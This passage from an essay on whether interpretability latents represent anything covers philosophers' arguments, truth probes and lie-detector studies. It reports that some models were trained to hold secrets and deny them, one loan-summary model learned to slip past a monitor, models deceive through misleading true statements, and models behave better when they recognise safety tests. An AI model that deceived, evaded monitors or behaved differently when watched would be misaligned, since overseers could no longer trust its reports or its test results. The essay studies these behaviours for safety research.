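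*A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) describes Anders Søgaard's proposal for connecting words to visible objects. On this proposal, the arrangement of a language model's word vectors can resemble the arrangement of a vision model's vectors for objects, so an AI system might match the two. But the distances between vectors may not determine which word goes with which object. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are 1 unit apart and each is 5 units from "car". If the picture vectors have the same distances, matching "dog" to pictures of wolves and "wolf" to pictures of dogs fits as well as the correct matching.

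More words would usually break the tie, but the language model doesn't use the match when it predicts text. The modular addition circuit showed a similar limit, since the same structure can add or multiply. The relations narrow down what a latent could be about, but choosing among the remaining candidates requires something else, such as the system's history or its use of the match.

### Hutto and Myin on information

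Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a radical form of *enactivism*, the view that cognition consists in an organism's activity in its surroundings. Their objection in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) doesn't depend on the difference between machines and animals:

1. Scientific theories of content start from information in the sense of reliable correlation, like that between a tree's rings and its age.
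2. A state with content presents things as being a certain way, so it can be true or false.
3. A correlation presents nothing. A tree with a missing ring hasn't made a mistake about its age.
4. When a system uses a correlation to guide what it does, it still uses only a correlation.
5. So carrying information, even information that a system uses, isn't having content.

They accept that natural selection can direct a frog's behaviour at flies, but deny that it determines whether the frog takes them to be flies, food or small dark things. In their view, content arises only in shared practices such as language, in which people hold one another to standards of truth. They call the difficulty of explaining how content could arise from things that lack it the *hard problem of content*.

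On Hutto and Myin's view, the coffee latent merely correlates with both coffee and coffins, so its firing on coffins is not an error. Their argument in effect supports the causal reading, because it implies that researchers should keep the experiments and drop the word "misfires".

Language models are an awkward case for this view because their training data come from the practices that are supposed to create content. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give a reason to doubt that a model takes part in those practices as we do. They judge language models by enactive conditions for agency and find that a model, which they call a library that talks, isn't the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms or goals. Their topic is agency, but if a model has no standards of its own, perhaps only we can count its states as false. But people also learn their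 standards of truth from others.

Defenders of content usually resist step 4, because they think a history of success and failure in a state's use is what makes it possible for the state to be wrong. A more modest reply is to define *functional content* as what a state tracks and how later processing uses it for a task, and to claim only that this explains behaviour. Hutto and Myin could accept nearly all of such an explanation, because they accept the tracking and the use. They would deny that failing at a task amounts to being false, since a flat tyre also fails at its task without being false, but interpretability researchers can explain a circuit without settling that disagreement.

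### Bickhard on codes

Mark Bickhard, a psychologist and philosopher, thinks that most theories of representation mistake it for a kind of code. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, and this works because the operator already knows the letter. Bickhard's argument generalises from the example:

1. A code gives a sign content by pairing it with something that already has content for the user.
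2. If all of a system's representations were codes, the chain of pairings would have to end in basic ones.
3. We might suppose that each basic one stands for whatever correlates with it. But to use the correlation as a code, the system would already have to know what is at the other end.
4. So codes can pass content on but can't be where it comes from.

An SAE latent with a label fits this description well. The list of labels is the codebook, and whoever wrote the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge already knew about the bridge, but the network has no codebook. Bickhard's argument therefore shows that the label can't give the latent its content. The measurements could still be right, because later layers respond to the latent's direction whether or not anyone has labelled it.

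Bickhard also requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, since otherwise it couldn't learn from them. In his own theory, representation begins with anticipation. A state of the organism indicates what will happen if it acts in a certain way. If it acts and something else happens, the indication was false, and the organism can find this out for itself.

Next-token prediction looks a little like this, but during training a separate procedure computes the error and adjusts the weights. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects the code comes closer. One could search for a latent that is active when the agent expects its tests to pass, then check whether a failed test changes the latent and whether that change leads to the correction. A positive result would be a causal finding, and by Bickhard's standard it would also be some evidence of content.

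### Where representation comes from

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Yiling Wu (2026) asks how a physical system first comes to represent anything, and argues that current theories of content presuppose what they would need to explain. In Wu's sense, a state represents something if it is directed at that thing, the system uses the state according to what it is about, and the state can be wrong by the system's own standards. A correlation isn't enough, and neither is a *statistical encoding*, such as an activation that compresses regularities in the training data.

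Wu examines five frameworks and finds the same pattern in each. Teleosemantics can appeal to natural selection without assuming representation, since selection can act on things that represent nothing. But the theory assigns content only to states that other parts of the system already use as guides, and Wu counts this use as part of what needed explaining. Explaining it by an earlier organisation of the same kind raises the same question, and calling the organisation innate only moves the question to the species' history. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by genetic replication.

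A defender of teleosemantics can say that the frog's tongue strikes when a certain cell fires, and describe how selection shaped that link, without mentioning content. Wu replies that this describes a physical process without explaining why the cell's state counts as a representation. But the defender claims that representing consists in having this kind of use and history, and that there is therefore no further fact to explain. One can reject this claim, but it isn't circular.

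Neural networks make the issue unusually clear because researchers can record a circuit forming during training, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition. The record would be the same whether teleosemantics is right that a direction starts to be about something at some stage, or Wu is right that even a complete record wouldn't explain why it does.

Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when familiar wording or associations no longer matched the logic of a task. Wu takes these results to be consistent with statistical encoding, but doesn't claim to prove that language models lack representations. The studies are weak evidence here because they tested older models and looked only at outputs. The experiments in which Llama3-70B applied a pattern to arbitrary words are some evidence against Wu's view.

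### Embodied explanation

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) apply enactivism to the explanations themselves in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They hold that people come to understand a system by acting on it and seeing what happens, so an explanation should give them something to act on.

Their example is a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. A simple rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is clearly another cause. Patients with 2 points or more qualify. An older patient with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result brings the total to 2.5. Anyone can see that the troponin result changed the decision. A chatbot given the same facts offers fluent reasons,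 but when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

Pafla and colleagues doubt that looking inside the model would help, and they point to the hand-made groups of features in the Dallas example. They warn of what Brian Cantwell Smith calls an *inscription error*, in which people impose their own categories on a system and then mistake them for a discovery. Labels do carry this risk, but the swap experiments could have failed, and a grouping that reflected only the researchers' habits would have given no reason to expect the swaps to produce the right capitals.

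Pafla and colleagues accept that features and circuits can help experts analyse and debug a model, but deny that they work as everyday explanations for the people who use it, so their conclusion is also narrower than a general attack on interpretability. This limit doesn't depend on whether features and circuits represent anything. Latents that met every philosopher's conditions for representation could still be useless to a nurse, and a control for one latent might help her even if the latent represented nothing, as long as its effects were dependable.

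### Do the arguments also apply to brains?

Like latents, neurons have no direct contact with the Golden Gate Bridge. They receive signals from other cells, or from sense organs that respond to light and pressure, and nothing in the brain looks up what the signals stand for. In principle, someone could also calculate the neurons' activity on paper. If an argument against latents also implies that no brain state is about anything, the argument seems more likely to be wrong than the belief that people have thoughts about bridges.

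Searle argued that a program simulating the neurons of a Chinese speaker would copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's biological power to produce understanding, just as a simulated storm gets nobody wet. This exempts brains from his objection, but he never identified the power, so we can't check whether a network lacks it. Harnad can exempt brains because they belong to animals that see and handle things. Bickhard also accepts that brains have content but denies that coding explains it. He thinks that saying a neuron "encodes" an edge is the same mistake as saying a latent encodes a bridge.

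Hutto and Myin accept much of the conclusion. They think that animals perceive and act without content, and that people do much of their perceiving and acting without it too. Cojocariu gives the example of a cat following a mouse, whose whole body is organised around the chase although it thinks nothing true or false about the mouse. Hutto and Myin allow content to people who share a language, so they can accept that you can think about bridges, but they still have to show that neuroscience doesn't need neural content.

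Neuroscientists and philosophers also disagree about when to call a neural state a representation. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises several contributions to a journal issue on representation in brains and AI. John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue there that we can explain and predict just as much by treating a neural state as a causal link between input and behaviour, and that calling it a representation should require evidence of how later processing uses it. Kenneth Aizawa, replying to the same body of work, argues that scientists may infer representations, as they infer other unobserved causes, because representations explain behaviour.

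Anyone who agrees with Krakauer and Ramsey about the brain has the same reason to prefer the causal reading of a latent. But if someone accepts that neurons represent edges, they can't deny that the Golden Gate Bridge latent represents the bridge merely because it is a number inside a mechanism. They have to name a relevant difference, such as consciousness, a body, or a history in which being wrong about bridges mattered.

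## Which uses of interpretability depend on content?

Some practical uses of interpretability depend on what an internal state represents, while others can be judged by their effects alone. Someone who denies that latents represent anything can still increase a latent's activation and see what the model writes. They will find it harder to use a latent to catch a lie. Lying is commonly defined as stating something one believes to be false, so catching a lie means comparing what the model wrote with what an internal state represents.

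### Steering, pruning and monitoring

Ronge and colleagues describe an experiment by Durmus and colleagues (2024), who lowered a model's score on a test for social bias by holding a latent labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" at a positive value. If the label were wrong and the latent tracked the style of encyclopaedias instead, the bias score would be just as low. The mistake would matter only where nobody had measured the effect, for instance if a company inferred from the label that the steered model would also be fair when ranking job applicants.

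Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller or to take away an ability. If a developer deletes directions labelled "French" and the model's Spanish gets worse, a Spanish test will reveal it. An alarm for unusual activations doesn't need labels, since developers can score it by how often it goes off before a failure and how often it gives a false alarm. A bad label on the alarm mostly wastes investigators' time.

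Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged SAEs by a standard like this in March 2025, and then gave basic research on them lower priority. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the detector's training data. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few SAE latents did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and SAEs trained on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team still found SAEs useful for exploring data, for example for spotting flaws in a dataset.

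This is a reason not to use SAEs to detect a property one can already label, but it has little bearing on whether latents represent anything. Ronge and colleagues found that steering with SAEs is fragile, and they conclude that the field should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on predicting and controlling outputs. That is good advice for steering and alarms, but it doesn't help with detecting lies, because a liar and someone who is sincerely mistaken can produce the same output.

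### Early truth probes

A truth probe is meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained such probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. At the three layers they tried, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts.

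They then negated the statements. On sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Training on the positive versions of the same facts, along with 550 negated statements about companies, raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

A probe can do worse than guessing if it has found something that goes with truth in plain statements and against it in negated ones. Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They report that models have one direction for truth in general and another whose relation to truth depends on whether the statement is negated. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $s$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and suppose the activation is

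$$h = (t,\; 2ts)$$

Plain statements then give $(1,2)$ when true and $(-1,-2)$ when false, so a probe trained only on them learns the direction $(1,2)$. A true negated statement gives $(1,-2)$, which scores $1-4=-3$, so the probe classifies it as false. In this idealised case it gets every negated statement wrong. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements would give the direction $(1,0)$, which classifies every statement correctly.

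Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes it when its answer isn't confident. But a probe that detects only the word "not" can satisfy both perfectly by giving 1 to every plain statement and 0 to every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this pattern at the last layer, where the average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of the plain statements were true. Accuracy at the three layers was between 50 and 57 per cent.

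The trouble isn't confined to the word "not". For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of statements,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x, \text{ or not } P) = 1$$

So "true and commonly believed" meets the requirement of adding up to 1 just as "true" does. Labelled data doesn't rule out this alternative either. Researchers can label a statement only if they are sure of the answer, and nearly all such statements are also widely believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say in public.

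These rivals would matter to anyone using the probe as a lie detector. If the probe actually tracked "commonly believed", it would classify a popular myth as honest even when the model had the correct information, and it would flag an unpopular truth as dishonest. Training the model to satisfy this probe would teach it to agree with most people.

### Better datasets and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered some of these criticisms in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built sets of simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They added negated versions of the first two, and for numbers they paired "larger than" with "smaller than". They also wanted to rule out that the probes merely detected likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model rates most likely is France, which makes the sentence false.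 Across the negated city statements, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, so truth probes that generalised to them had to be detecting something other than likelihood.

The probes transferred well in the larger LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. This is much better evidence than high accuracy on a single topic.

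The team also moved activations along the probe's direction and watched whether the model completed "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. Write $D$ for the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. They scored an attempt to make false statements look true by

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.85 when trained on statements about cities and their negations. Logistic regression on the same data gave a direction that scored only 0.33, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on the translations.

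In a control, a direction trained on likely and unlikely nonfactual text scored 0.70 in the same test. All the test statements were translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so the intervention can't separate the two. Marks and Tegmark also concede that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their simple, uncontroversial statements.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer transformer to offer an explanation of why a text predictor would track truth. In the training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so separating true from false helps the network predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. On a theory that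 bases content on function, this history helps to explain why a direction might represent truth. But it fits the content "this text comes from a reliable source" equally well, and that is another property a lie detector shouldn't confuse with truth.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

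- **Accuracy**: what we decode from the state is mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence**: the decoded beliefs fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a strong belief in a statement should go with a strong disbelief in its negation.
- **Uniformity**: the same way of decoding works for cities, numbers and people.
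- **Use**: the state helps to determine what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein defend accuracy as a starting condition on belief, even though people have plenty of false beliefs. If a model's beliefs are to explain its success, they should be mostly true. Once we have a decoder that works on easy cases, we can look for systematic errors. We can also test for coherence on statements whose truth nobody knows. For example, we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

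The list includes use because a probe can recover information that the model never relies on. In their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann imagine forecasting share prices using the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. Someone who reverses his advice will make excellent predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions and keeps buying the wrong shares.

The Marks and Tegmark directions do reasonably well on accuracy and, in the larger models, on uniformity. Their interventions give some evidence that the model uses these directions, but only when it has just seen examples of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE. Evidence that the same direction affects what the model tells a user, or what it does with a tool, would be more convincing.

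These criteria are mostly tests that someone who prefers the causal reading could run and accept, but choosing what to test depends on content. To judge accuracy, we compare a state with the facts, which we can't do until we have paired the state with a statement. If we pair it with "true" when it tracks "commonly believed", every later judgement about honesty rests on the same mistake.

### Models trained to lie

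A lie detector also needs examples of lies, which are harder to obtain than they seem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling an example as strategic deception requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, which may not be definite in current models. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may be acting on reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model that plays a secret agent in a story may be following instructions. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may have changed what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

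Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The summaries are misleading whatever is going on inside the model, so its outputs are enough to decide whether to use it for loans. But whether a deception detector should flag it depends on whether the model was concealing something or had simply learned to write harshly about some applicants.

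In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build better examples. They trained versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have a secret, such as a fixed belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the team kept only cases where this reasoning showed the belief. They also tested the models on tasks where the belief would matter without anyone asking about it. For example, one model used the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On such tasks, versions of one base model showed their learned belief about gender in 60 per cent of cases, and versions of the other did so in 78 per cent.

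The team compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies that a prompt had told the model to tell. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
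| Unrelated questions | yes/no probabilities on 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another AI model scored 0.82 on the trained lies by reading the written reasoning. But Cooney and colleagues had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them, which favours this method.

Some of the failure comes from calibration. On trained lies, the Apollo probe still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about three times in four, so it retained some information even though its threshold for calling something a lie no longer worked. A second experiment gave untrained models the same secrets through a prompt. The Apollo probe again did little better than chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85. This suggests that the Apollo probe fails on this kind of secret in general, whereas the Did-You-Lie probe is weakened by training a model to lie.

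Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. But on GLM 5.1, one of the strong models, the best single-layer detector reached only 0.91. If it caught 91 per cent of lies and passed 91 per cent of honest answers, and one answer in a thousand was a lie, only about one in a hundred of the answers it flagged would be a lie.

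Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that they will help auditors find bad behaviour, even if they respond to something that only accompanies lying. That hope is about effects, and the results don't rule it out. The stronger is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe that it has goal G, with 95 per cent confidence". This needs the representational reading, and current detectors are far from good enough for it. The testing is also circular, as the team acknowledges. To show that a model holds a belief it denies, someone must already be able to detect the lie, so the test set can contain only lies that are detectable somehow.

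Asking a model whether it lied can work surprisingly well. In an experiment reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models classified their own statements as truthful or not. They ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest statement 82 per cent of the time on average, and the best technique raised this to 88 per cent. Some of the lies had been trained into the models, but the models hadn't been trained to defend those lies in other contexts. A model that was trying to hide its lies could presumably still do so when asked.

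Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can reliably deceive by making misleading statements that are not false. For example, a model asked whether a used car has ever been in an accident might answer, truthfully, that it passed its last inspection. A probe for statements that the model takes to be false would not flag that answer. Catching this sort of deception requires knowing what the model is trying to make the user believe.

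### Whole propositions and attitudes

In 2025, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers proposed that interpretability should aim at such states directly, an approach he calls *propositional interpretability*. Most work on features recovers concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or being closed. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is closed". An *attitude* is a stance towards a proposition. For example, a system may believe that the bridge is closed, doubt it or want it to be closed. Chalmers's ideal is a log of all of an AI system's important attitudes over time.

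A list of active latents isn't such a log. Latents for the bridge and for closure might both be active because the model believes that the bridge is closed, because the user has asked whether it is, or because a character in a story hopes it will be. The difference is crucial for a safety audit, since "The developers will shut me down" is alarming if it is a belief that guides an agent's plans but harmless if it is a line in a film script.

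In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that internal evidence can't identify an attitude without a study of behaviour. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and *acceptance*. A defence lawyer may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says, fits with the rest of her argument and can cover many subjects. Such a state could therefore meet the criteria for belief reasonably well, and a probe that found it wouldn't show whether it was belief or acceptance.

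We can distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances. Acceptance should vary with what is practically at stake, so the lawyer drops it when a friend asks whether to lend her client money. Belief should stay the same across such contexts and change with the evidence. But Friedman and Duede also mention theories on which beliefs are fragmented, and different contexts activate different fragments. If those theories are right, a state that varies with context might still be a belief, which makes the test much harder to interpret.

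The objection is convincing, but it doesn't make internal evidence useless. A researcher can vary the stakes while recording the candidate state. If the state stays the same while the model's answer changes, she has learned something that the answers alone wouldn't have shown. But she can't identify a direction as a belief without some theory of how beliefs and acceptances affect behaviour. The same is true of goals. Friedman and Duede discuss work by Iwan Williams on whether internal states that specify which task a model performs count as intentions. He finds that they have some characteristics of intentions, such as abstract content, but not all.

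Misidentifying a model's attitude toward a proposition can be as serious as misidentifying the proposition. For example, an auditor might find a state with the content "I must not copy my own weights" and record it as a firm commitment. If the model accepts the rule only while the stakes are low, the audit will be most misleading in the high-stakes situations it was meant to cover.

### A model's reports about itself

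A model could save researchers much of this work by reporting on its own states, if its reports were accurate. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested the accuracy of such reports by planting states whose supposed content he knew. He found a direction for a concept, added it to the activations of a Claude model, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when he chose a good layer and strength.

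In another of his experiments, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and then asked whether the word was intended. The model usually answered that it was an accident. When he had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often answered that the word was intended and made up a reason for it. So the answer depended on the model's internal states as well as on the text, but the model's reports about itself aren't reliable, since an injected concept can make them wrong.

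Naming the concept requires more than noticing a change. The report "Something unusual is happening" is correct if someone has altered the model's activations, whatever they represent, but "I am thinking about bread" is correct only if the altered state is about bread. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found evidence that the models they studied could detect a change without reliable access to what it was about. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

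A content-blind alarm could still be useful, for example to warn that somebody has tampered with a model, but it would not help anyone who wanted to know the model's goals. The scoring of reports in Lindsey's experiments also depends on the injected direction meaning what the researcher says it means. If a direction labelled "bread" really stands for "breakfast", a model that answers "breakfast" is right but gets marked wrong.

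### Feature labels in system cards

Developers have begun to use such labels as evidence in *system cards*, the reports they publish with new models. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic examined whether the model behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found that latents labelled as tracking fake or suspicious content had become more active on such tests during training. When they suppressed directions connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

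The change in behaviour is a causal result, and it is useful to know whatever the directions represent. But the labels must be right to support the explanation that the model had been behaving well partly because it knew it was being tested. The directions might instead track implausible stories, which safety tests often contain. In that case, the model may behave just as well in real use as in the tests, and the developer would be worrying about the wrong thing. The developer could check by looking for the same activity on real requests that sound far-fetched and on tests that look ordinary.

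The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the latents labelled "this is a test" don't activate, a developer may conclude that the model took the situation to be real. But the model may have recognised the test in a way that the label is too narrow to cover, or that no latent in the dictionary captures. The developer would then treat good behaviour in the test as a guide to how the model behaves when nobody is checking.
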